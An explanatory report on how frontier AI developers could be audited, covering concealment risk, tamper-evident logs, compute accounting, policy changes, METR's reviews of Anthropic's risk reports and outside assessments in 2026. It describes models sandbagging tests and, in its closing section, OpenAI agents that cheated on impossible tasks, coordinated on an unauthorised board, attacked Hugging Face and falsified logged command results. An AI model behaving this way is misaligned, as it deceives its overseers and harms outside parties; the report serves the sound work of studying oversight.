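An auditor who cuts *c* from 10% to 5% and inspects only 59 records has a lower detection risk than one who leaves *c* at 10% and inspects every record offered.

Concealment can do more damage than a wrongly set clock. A clock error affects important and unimportant records alike, but a company that hides evidence chooses what to hide and would probably start with its worst failures. If a company hides one of its forty models, it hides only 2.5% of them, but if that model is the only one that skipped the procedure, the company has hidden all of its material failures.

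Nobody has good data on *c* for AI companies, but a reader can estimate it roughly by multiplying the chance that a company with a material failure would try to hide it by the chance that the attempt would succeed. If these are 20% and 50%, *c* is 10%. Better evidence lowers the second figure. It may also lower the first, because a company that expects to be caught has less reason to try. Honest omissions also add to *c*, for example if nobody thought to list an old research model.

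### Evidence the company does not fully control

An auditor can lower *c* with evidence that comes from outside the company, or that the company cannot change without leaving a trace. Brundage and colleagues describe six kinds of such evidence, mostly for use at AAL-3 and AAL-4.

**Compute accounting** means checking a company's use of computing power against what it has declared. The auditor establishes how much computing power the company had, then subtracts declared jobs and verified idle time. An undeclared job cannot have used more than the remainder. For example, 100,000 chips running for a year supply 876 million chip-hours. If declared jobs and verified idle time account for 97% of that, about 26 million chip-hours are unexplained. The auditor can rule out a secret training run that needs 50 million chip-hours, but not one that needs 1 million. This is why the AAL-3 example conclusion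 refers to runs above an agreed size. For the release claim, compute accounting tests whether the list of forty models is complete, at least for large new models. It does not show whether the company tested any of them properly.

**Tamper-evident logs** make later changes to records detectable. Each entry gets a short digital fingerprint calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old entry also changes every fingerprint after it. If the company regularly deposits its latest fingerprint with an outsider, the auditor can recalculate the chain and check whether it still matches. In the release example, this would show whether the entry for a test existed before the entry for the executive's signature. The log does not show that an entry was true when it was written, so the auditor still has to test the content.

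**Hardware attestation** lets an auditor check what a chip is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which uses the key to sign a record of the software it has loaded. The auditor checks the signature and compares the record with the approved version. This could confirm that customers receive the model the testers examined, with the same safeguards. The result covers only the chips the auditor knows about and depends on trusting the manufacturer. At AAL-4, auditors would therefore also take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering.

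**Unannounced inspection** gives a company less time to prepare. An auditor might visit a data centre, interview staff at short notice or ask to watch that day's release. AS 2401 suggests surprise procedures where fraud is a risk, such as counting cash without warning. In ACFE's data, organisations that used surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000, compared with $149,000 for the others, and discovered frauds in 8 months instead of 16. The study did not assign surprise audits at random, so better management may explain part of the difference. An inspection gives direct evidence only of the day it takes place, and the auditor has to infer what happens on other days.

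**Several independent teams** protect readers against an incompetent or compromised auditor. They protect much less against concealment if the company shows every team the same selected evidence. With *c* at 10% and *d* at 5%, two fully independent teams would both miss a failure about 2% of the time. If any failure hidden from one team is also hidden from the other, the figure is about 10.2%. The teams therefore need different sources of evidence as well as different staff. Brundage and colleagues specify "no shared dependencies" between them at AAL-4.

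**Whistleblower channels and bounties** can reveal things that the company never shows the auditor. Tips uncover far more frauds than auditors do, which is a strong argument for letting staff contact the auditor directly. The evidence for paying them is weaker. ACFE found that the 14% of victim organisations that offered rewards discovered frauds four months sooner, but their median loss was only 7% lower. The auditor has to check each tip, since the person may be mistaken or have a grudge. A lack of tips means little if staff don't know about the channel or don't trust it.

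The six are at very different stages of readiness.

| Evidence | State in October 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Developers can produce records of their own use, and AAL-2 already calls for them | Independent checks on those records, and reliable proof of what a training run did, which is still a research problem |
| Tamper-evident logs | A mature technique, which public registers of website certificates already use | Installation across a developer's systems, and the formally verified tools that AAL-4 requires |
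| Hardware attestation | Some AI chips support it, but the trials Brundage and colleagues describe used only small systems outside production | Use across an entire fleet of chips, and checks on the supply chain |
| Unannounced inspection | Needs no new technology | A right of entry for auditors, and enough inspectors |
| Several independent teams | Possible now for narrow questions | Enough qualified organisations, and a way to choose them that the company doesn't control |
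| Whistleblower channels and bounties | California requires large frontier developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel | Channels that lead to the auditor, and money for bounties |

The last three rows depend on contracts, people and money. Brundage and colleagues place regular unannounced inspections and whistleblower bounties at AAL-4, but a developer could agree to both in an AAL-2 audit today. That audit would not justify an AAL-4 conclusion, because a large secret training run could still go undetected. It would be a good candidate for the plus sign described earlier, with a rating of AAL-2+ and the additions listed in its report.

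### How nuclear inspectors set their goals

The safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the closest working example of the arms-control inspections that inspired AAL-4. The IAEA, a UN-linked body, checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. A state declares its material, and inspectors verify the declaration. They plan their work on the assumption that the state could cheat, without accusing it of cheating.

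The IAEA sets numerical detection goals based on this assumption. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, for example 8 kg of plutonium. The agency also sets a time limit for detection, based on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The limit is one month for separated plutonium and one year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors then choose a detection probability, often 90% for the most sensitive material.

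These goals determine how many items to check. Suppose a store holds *N* sealed containers, and a state would have to empty *r* of them to obtain a significant quantity. If inspectors accept a chance *β* of missing the diversion, they need to check roughly:

> n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/r))

If a state stores plutonium in 200 containers of 2 kg each, it would have to empty four to get 8 kg. Inspectors would need to check about 88 containers for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four. Nuclear inspectors start from the smallest diversion that could be dangerous, whereas an auditor of a safeguard log chooses an error rate that readers can tolerate.

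The calculation covers only declared containers, so it does not address the problem of *c*. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared material. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it give inspectors access to more places, sometimes at short notice, and let them take environmental samples, which may reveal undeclared work.

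An AI auditor could state a goal in the same form, such as "a 90% chance of detecting, within a month, any undisclosed training run above a stated size". Readers would learn far more from this than from "very high assurance", and experts could argue about each number. Unlike the eight-kilogram threshold for plutonium, the size threshold would need regular revision, because better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given ability. An auditor also cannot discover the theft of a model by counting what is left, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

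The IAEA also has legal authority that private auditors lack, because it works under agreements between governments and can report a state that breaks them to the UN Security Council. A company that hires an auditor voluntarily can usually end the contract. An AAL-4 audit under a treaty between governments would be closer to the nuclear system than one a developer commissioned for its customers.

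### A model that underperforms on tests

An honest company can still give its auditor a false picture, because its model may score below its real abilities on a test. Researchers call this sandbagging when it is strategic, meaning that the model performs worse if a high score would have unwelcome consequences. A company can also cause low scores by testing half-heartedly, which is concealment if it does so on purpose.

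Most of the evidence described above does not help with a sandbagging model. A tamper-evident log would preserve the misleading score, and hardware attestation would confirm that the right model produced it. The auditor needs evidence about the model itself, for example from training it further on the task to see whether hidden ability appears, or from examining what happens inside it during the test. An auditor who can only send questions and read answers can do little of this.

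Under the AAL scheme, auditors should begin investigating sandbagging at AAL-2, helped by access to the model's internals. They still trust the company, so AAL-2 is meant to handle a deceptive model at an honest company but not a deceptive company. At AAL-3, auditors examine the models' internals much more thoroughly, but Brundage and colleagues still list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) among the remaining uncertainties. AAL-4 adds a great deal of protection against deception by the company but, as described, much less against deception by the model.

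The two problems add up. Let *e* be the chance that the model's behaviour on tests hides a dangerous ability. The auditor finds the failure only if the company has not hidden it, the model has not hidden it and the ordinary tests work:

> detection risk = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − e) × (1 − d)

If *c* and *e* are both 10% and *d* is 5%, detection risk is 23%. Perfect protection against a deceptive company would reduce the risk to 14.5%. An auditor who reports a high assurance level for a claim about a model's abilities should therefore explain how they dealt with *e*, because records and hardware checks cannot support that part of the conclusion.

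### Whether the protection is worth its price

An AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit costs several million dollars a year, which companies that spend billions on computing can afford, though a small developer perhaps cannot. Suppose the extra work costs $5 million a year and reduces *c* from 10% to 1%, which lowers detection risk from 14.5% to about 6%. If there is a 5% chance that the developer has a material failure, the extra work has about a 0.43% chance of catching one that an ordinary audit would miss. The work would then be worth its cost if the failure would cause more than about $1.2 billion of harm and catching it would prevent that harm.

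A claim about safeguards against biological weapons could easily meet that test, but few claims about a customer-service model would. The inputs are guesses, and if *c* is only 2% to begin with, the potential harm would have to be much larger to justify the cost. The calculation also leaves out deterrence, which favours the extra work.

Security is a more serious objection than cost. Every additional auditor with access to model weights or detailed logs is another person a thief could target. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen. They suggest having auditors work on company premises, on monitored devices, with only part of the team able to see the most sensitive material. Attestation and digital fingerprints can reduce the risk further, because they let an auditor check that two models are identical without holding a copy.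 They can't replace interviews or full access to a model's internals, so the risk is hardest to avoid when the auditor is also worried about sandbagging.

Staff privacy deserves more weight than it usually gets. Employees who know that an AAL-3 auditor can read their messages about safety may stop writing down their doubts, which would harm the company's own safety work and deprive the auditor of good evidence. Clear limits would help. For example, auditors could have routine access only to decision records and need a specific reason to read personal messages. Protecting staff also helps auditors, whose best chance of learning about a hidden failure may be an employee who trusts them enough to report it.

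Companies may also resent auditors who treat them as potential liars. Most AI assessments are voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work closely with companies and let them fix problems before publication. A company that feels accused might share less or refuse the next audit. Accountants reduce this friction by making scepticism routine, so asking a bank to confirm a client's balance doesn't imply suspicion of that client. AI auditors could do the same by applying the same surprise visits and log checks to every developer at a given level. If a company still denies access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences.

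Honest companies have the most to gain from accepting such checks. Without them, an honest developer and a skilled deceiver can show an auditor the same records and receive the same report, so a careful reader has to trust both less. A developer could start by accepting the checks only for the claim outsiders have most reason to doubt, such as that it has no undisclosed large models, and get ordinary reasonable assurance on the rest.

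## Signing off on predictions and judgements

Even a developer that hides nothing makes some claims that auditors cannot verify from records. These include promises, such as "we will not deploy a model unless its safeguards meet our standard", and judgements, such as "the risk is low". Company accounts contain many of both, and accountants have rules on which parts of a prediction an auditor can sign off on.

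### Forecasts, estimates and going concern

The IAASB's standard on predictions, ISAE 3400, covers forecasts and projections. Forecasts rest on what managers expect to happen, while projections rest at least partly on hypothetical events, such as a merger that may not happen. The auditor considers whether the assumptions are reasonable and disclosed, and whether the company calculated the figures correctly from them. The auditor gives no opinion on whether the predicted results will occur.

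Suppose the developer with the safeguard log forecasts that its reviewers will read every flagged conversation within a day throughout next year. The developer assumes that the number of flagged conversations will double to 400,000, or about 1,096 a day, and that 14 reviewers will be on duty each day, reading 80 conversations each, for a total capacity of 1,120. The auditor can check the arithmetic with near certainty and compare the figure of 80 with this year's log. The auditor can also look for evidence against the doubling, but nobody can confirm it yet. The forecast leaves a margin of only 24 conversations a day and depends on conversations arriving evenly. Readers need to know about that assumption because one busy weekend would make the forecast wrong.

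Under ISAE 3400, the report on this forecast would normally combine two levels of assurance. The auditor would say that nothing had come to their attention to suggest that the assumptions were an unreasonable basis for the forecast, and would give a positive opinion on the calculation. The report would also warn that actual results will probably differ, perhaps materially. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, makes a similar split. It permits limited assurance on the assumptions behind a forecast, but either level for historical figures.

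American accountants give stronger assurance on forecasts. Under AT-C 305, an accountant who examines a forecast gives a positive opinion that the assumptions are suitably supported and provide a reasonable basis for it. The accountant may not offer the weaker assurance of a review instead, because the American standard on reviews excludes forecasts. In both systems, the opinion does not cover whether the forecast comes true. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 301*, an older American standard, the company remains responsible for the forecast even if the accountant helped to identify the assumptions.

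Auditors also have to judge estimates within ordinary accounts, such as how much of its lending a bank will never recover. Under ISA 540, they can wait for later events that bear on the figure, test how the company produced it, or make their own estimate and compare the two. They also check last year's estimates for signs of bias. An estimate that turns out wrong may still have been reasonable when the company made it.

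The nearest accounting parallel to "the risk is low" is probably going concern, the assumption that a company will stay in business. Managers must assess it for at least the next twelve months. The auditor then judges whether the assumption is appropriate and whether there is a material uncertainty that readers should know about. A clean report does not guarantee that the company will survive. Auditors can make this judgement because company failures are common enough to study and have familiar warning signs, such as missed loan payments, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

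ISSA 5000 extends the same approach to sustainability targets. If a company plans to halve its emissions by 2035, the auditor can report on whether it described the target, the method and the assumptions as the criteria require, but doesn't give assurance that the company will meet the target.

An auditor can divide a promise such as "we will not deploy unless..." in the same way. The auditor can give reasonable assurance that the company kept the promise last year and that its software currently blocks unapproved releases. The auditor could also examine whether the company has enough staff and computing power to carry out the promised tests. But no procedure can show that the executives will keep the promise when a rival is about to launch.

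### Testing the criteria

Before accepting any of this work, an auditor must decide whether the criteria are suitable. The table applies ISAE 3000's tests for suitability to clauses that developers have written. The first three examples come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and the last two from Anthropic's thresholds.

| Test | What it requires | Framework clause | Difficulty |
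|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps users make decisions | Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors | A customer learns that the company is no worse than its rivals, which may all be dangerous |
| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing that could change a user's decision | Most frameworks cover fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | A new kind of danger falls outside the audit |
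| Reliability | Different auditors would reach similar results | A company "may consider" a pause, or will act "as appropriate" | Almost any decision complies |
| Neutrality | The criteria are free from bias | The company sets, and can reword, the threshold its own models must stay below | It can choose wording that its latest model does not meet |
| Understandability | Users can tell what the result means | A model crosses the line by "functionally replacing" rare experts | Readers may not know which experts, or how complete the replacement must be |

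Under ISAE 3000, vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. Anthropic's promise to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review of its risk reports, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is an example. The company could go years without a review and still be working towards one, so an auditor could report which reviews took place but could hardly find a breach.

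A numerical threshold helps only if people can measure it. One of Anthropic's tests for dangerous automation of AI research is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. To apply this test, an auditor needs to know how and over what period the company measures pace, and how it separates the effect of AI from that of extra staff or computing power. If the company wrote those rules down before collecting the data, two auditors could probably reach the same answer.

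The scoring study gives some idea of how common the problem is. The median framework scored 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. For each of the 780 pairs of developer and criterion, the researchers, mostly at the risk-management group SaferAI, published a score, the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

| Dimension | Median score | Score from combining the best practice of every company |
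|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Governance may have the highest ceiling because companies can copy governance practices from other industries. Even so, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. In their frameworks, companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of describing them, so an auditor has nothing to test until the safeguards are finished.

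These percentages are weak evidence about how safe the companies are. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They did not check whether companies kept their commitments, and they acknowledge that the scoring is subjective. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do, with 33 indicators in six areas, but examines the frameworks in less detail. The study is useful to auditors for its conclusion that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. An auditor therefore cannot give either limited or reasonable assurance that a company has kept such commitments.

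### Taking apart "the risk is low"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The accompanying *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and risks, states that Anthropic's overall assessment "remains that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic refers readers to its August *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasons behind this assessment. That report sets out eight main claims.

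An auditor who signed the whole sentence would be vouching for five different things.

| Part | Example | Highest level it could bear |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Opus 5.5 had the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit | Reasonable |
| Process | Staff completed the review that Anthropic requires before using a model internally | Reasonable |
| Assumptions | Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | Limited |
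| Inference | The facts and assumptions together justify "low" | Limited at most, and only with a prior definition of "low" |
| Outcome | Misalignment will not cause a catastrophe | None |

In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic describes testing the model in thousands of simulated scenarios. An auditor could check the facts in this account by rerunning a sample of the scenarios, confirming that the tested model was the released one and recalculating the scores.

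Facts about safeguards can be just as important, and companies do get them wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people used, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Russian article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) explains that an internal setting turned off both the filters and the logging. An auditor who sampled the logs would therefore have found nothing wrong, but comparing the number of conversations on the platforms with the number in the logs should have revealed the gap. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use, but acknowledged that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. Biological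 weapons are a separate part of the risk report, but the safeguards against misalignment also depend on monitoring being switched on.

Dated records and interviews could show who carried out the internal review, what they read and whether they finished before staff began using the model. Anthropic also asked its own model, Mythos 5, to read internal documents and assess the honesty of the August report. According to the Russian article, the model's review found the report mostly candid, but called one section more reassuring than the full record allowed and noted that the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. An auditor could confirm these events and would follow up both complaints. The model's review is not independent evidence, because Anthropic built the model and chose its documents.

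One assumption is that Anthropic's August argument still applies. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report covers events up to 15 July, about ten weeks before the release of Opus 5.5. Much of its argument concerns Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic also lists ways its assumptions could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. An auditor could ask specialists to search for contrary evidence and, if they find none, report that. A positive opinion would be hard to support, because no amount of searching shows that a model cannot hide what it can do.

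The third of the eight claims is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". Four weaker findings support it. Such misalignment is "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with deliberately bad training, "somewhat unlikely" given the actual training process, and "unlikely" given the alignment tests.

Whether four modest findings add up to a strong one depends on how independent they are. Suppose, for illustration, that "somewhat unlikely" means 30% and "unlikely" means 15%, and that each finding started from even odds. If the findings are independent, their odds multiply:

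> combined odds = 3/7 × 3/7 × 15/85 × 15/85 ≈ 0.0057

If the four findings are independent, the combined probability is about 0.6%, which most people would call very unlikely. If they all rest on the same evidence, it stays at about 15%. The truth is probably in between. A model that recognises when it is being tested would distort the results of the alignment tests, and if earlier models did the same, the experience with them would be distorted too. An expert reviewer can examine how far the findings overlap, a substantive judgement that no check of procedures would include.

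The seventh claim is that the threat modelling is "sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered the important ways harm could happen. Checking this resembles an auditor's test for missing entries, but there is no independent list of threats to compare the threat modelling with.

Waiting to see the outcome would not help the auditor much, because a record without incidents is weak evidence about how likely a rare event is, and the customers need to decide now.

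The word "low" would also need a definition before anyone signed off on it, stating the probability it covers, how much harm counts as catastrophic, and over what period. Anthropic's own use of the label shows how unclear it can be. In April 2026, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, rated the risk very low but higher than for previous models. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low" because the summary contradicted the body of the document, an error that an auditor comparing the two would have caught.

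In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 attributes the change to "increased uncertainty", so the rating partly describes how sure Anthropic is. This may explain why Opus 5.5 could get the best test scores to date without returning the rating to "very low". It also means that an auditor would have to verify what Anthropic believes as well as a property of the model.

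### Which version of the policy counts

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The August risk report contains further changes, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, the weapons threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers and now covers only those that functionally replace scarce human expertise. In September Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had not reached this threshold, partly because the model's weaknesses limit how well it can replace such expertise.

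An auditor of a year's releases therefore has to state which version of the company's policy applied to each release. The fairest choice is the version in force when the company decided on that release. If the developer in the running example changed its policy after six of its forty releases, the auditor would judge the first six against the old version and the other thirty-four against the new one, and the report would give the date of each version. Judging all forty against the latest version would let a company excuse past breaches by rewriting its policy.

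A company can delete a condition its model would fail, then release the model the next day without breaking any rule. The auditor can still establish some facts about the change with reasonable assurance, such as who approved it, when the company published it, and whether staff had already seen test results from a model that would have failed the old rule. The report should name any release that complied only because of the change.

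Accounting has a stricter rule. Under the international standard IAS 8, a company that voluntarily changes an accounting policy must normally recalculate the previous year's figures as if the new policy had always applied, so that readers can compare the two years. A developer could likewise report each model's result under both the old and the new threshold. This would be easy when the tests are the same and only the threshold has moved, but harder if the company had stopped running the old tests.

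Companies have good reasons to revise their policies. A threshold written in 2023 could easily rest on a poor measure of danger, and it would be foolish to keep it just to give auditors a stable benchmark. The scoring study makes a narrower complaint, that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening without change logs and reasons. Anthropic's August report lists the company's policy changes, which gives an auditor a place to start. However, the company's 34% score in 2025 was for a version of the policy that is no longer in force.

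### Process or substance

When a company claims that "the risk is low", auditors could check only the process. They would confirm that the company followed its method, that the right people reviewed the result and that the published summary matches the evidence. The argument for stopping there is that nobody can check the claim itself, because there is no agreed definition of acceptable risk, no record of past catastrophes to compare with and no reason to expect two experts to give the same rating. An auditor who signed off on the conclusion would then be lending authority to one more opinion.

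The opposing view is that competent experts can test the argument in a safety case and find steps that do not follow, even if nobody knows the true risk. Auditors already do this when they examine a bank's estimate of its losses. Process checks alone, like compliance checks, would also let a company pass with a bad method. Homewood and colleagues' proposal covers compliance and leaves reviews of adequacy to separate work, so it does not address this disagreement.

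METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a useful test of both views. The first was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In 2026, METR published two detailed reviews concerning Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that the model might act against its developer's interests, and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that the model might automate research. For each claim, METR separately rated the reasoning, the information provided and its own agreement.

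| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe through sabotage is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
| The model is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
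| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe through automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

The review of automated research shows how much an expert can check. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey that asked 16 staff how likely it was that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Respondents who put the chance at 45% and at 0.1% would have ticked the same box, so even unanimous answers could not support a judgement of "very low". METR recommended adding an option below 1%.

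METR also found that the survey's title and wording could have nudged staff towards low answers, and that Anthropic had followed up with the five people whose first answers implied a higher risk. It said the argument left out the threat that research could speed up dangerously without full automation, if AI carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction.

A process check would have missed most of this, since Anthropic ran the survey and used the answers. It would probably have caught one error. Anthropic had reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never answered the question directly. METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review but dropped the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

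The same reviews also support the sceptics. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with "very low" on automated research if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of its own evaluations and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. In the sabotage review, METR (2026) also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. METR in effect used all three approaches in ISA 540 when it tested the company's method, made its own measurements and used later events. But the company's method failed the test, and an auditor who had to sign before release would not have had the evidence from public use.

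Outsiders also cannot retrace all the reasoning. METR lowered the severity of one issue after Anthropic privately supplied more information about its scans of training environments, including a human check of the 4% that the scan had failed to process. Separately, METR learned of methodological problems in a test of the model's ability to do suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than reported, which was reassuring, but the problems made METR slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors elsewhere.

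Anthropic could also veto publication of the research review. METR reports no redactions and says it wants to move to a system in which companies can redact but not veto. The veto was still in place for the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, which METR published in October. That review covers the argument behind the September claim. It describes itself as relatively lightweight and is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. A reviewer with that access can judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence described but cannot check that the description is accurate, so this kind of review would have to be combined with an audit of the facts.

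On this record, expert review does assess substance, but it is much better at showing that an argument fails than at establishing that a risk is low. Nobody has shown that such reviews meet the reliability test either. An experiment could check this by giving two teams the same risk report and the same access, having them rate each claim independently, and publishing how often they agreed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside four developers, is a related step because METR formed its own view of the risk instead of grading a company's assessment.

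Until somebody runs that experiment, an expert reviewer could borrow the accountants' split conclusion. For the February argument about automated research, it might read:

> In our opinion, the company carried out the survey and tests it describes. The survey does not provide a reasonable basis for the conclusion that the risk is very low. Our own tests gave us no reason to believe that the conclusion is wrong. We express no opinion on whether a catastrophe will occur.

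## What the 2026 outside assessments could support

METR wrote its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports largely from material that Anthropic supplied. In the second half of 2026, outsiders began working inside the companies. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI into how its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic has given six METR staff roughly the same access as its own employees, according to the news site Infobae. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Two of them published their terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

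| | Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Three people, six days in three visits | Six people, continuing | Six people, four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks from early December |
| Access | 1.2 million message-board entries, about 1,300 agent transcripts, talks with nine researchers | Company laptops, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Relevant code and training data, models from several stages of training, monitoring records, approved staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, transcripts, safety case documents |
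| Exclusions | The main model, OpenAI's safeguards, its response, events after 13 July | Customer data, legally privileged material, details of model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | Anything further that OpenAI declines to share |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and nothing on internal-only models may appear |

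No team undertook to give an assurance opinion, but one can still ask what each could honestly sign.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Roughly a third of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

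Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, agreed with OpenAI on seven questions on 29 July. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

From an auditor's point of view, the team's best work was checking whether the records were complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts (records of each agent's actions and reasoning), selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 more broadly chosen transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. The team then drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its records accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 cannot support a much stronger claim, because even a perfect result rules out only a gap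 of 3% or more with 95% confidence. Many transcripts also lacked small pieces, so the team put its coverage of the agents' actions at a bit over 90%.

In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had falsified the logged result of a command. Every case the team found was an obvious small test, but the team might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the servers that held it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, but this management representation gives no assurance against tampering that OpenAI had not noticed. In a post on 6 October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical.

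The weakest part of the assessment was how the team read the transcripts. Most were too long for three people to read in six days, so the team had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, analyse them and produce well over a thousand pages of findings. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One described an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent label, without making clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the attackers had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading more transcripts with the same model would not remove this kind of bias, because it affects every transcript. Using a second model from another company might have exposed some of it.

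The strongest conclusion the evidence could bear is something like this:

> Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. We tested the records for completeness and believe they cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. AI agents did most of our reading, and we may have missed errors in their work or skilful falsification of the records. We give no conclusion on how training produced this behaviour, on other incidents or on OpenAI's response.

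The six-day assessment comes closest to AAL-1. It was shorter than AAL-1 calls for, but it included access to raw internal reasoning and a random completeness test, which AAL-1 usually doesn't provide. To reach AAL-2, the team would have needed months, direct access to OpenAI's data instead of files on request, and a review of the decisions and safeguards that let the attack happen.

OpenAI and the team had agreed to leave those subjects out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in July, just before the work began, METR wanted investigators to ask what motives drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training had produced them. The August team could study the agents' reasoning but not how training had produced it. It also could not ask whether the attack was part of a pattern. California's attorney general has since alleged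 in a lawsuit that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reported.

Readers commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong objected that the team was too small and the questions too narrow. One wrote that using the model under suspicion for the analysis would fail catastrophically if the models were scheming together. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite anyone next time. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the team back for more data, and that the result was much better than a company's account alone.

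Wijk and colleagues concede that they were aware they might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders again, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. An accountant would call that a threat to independence. Disclosing it is useful because readers can take it into account.

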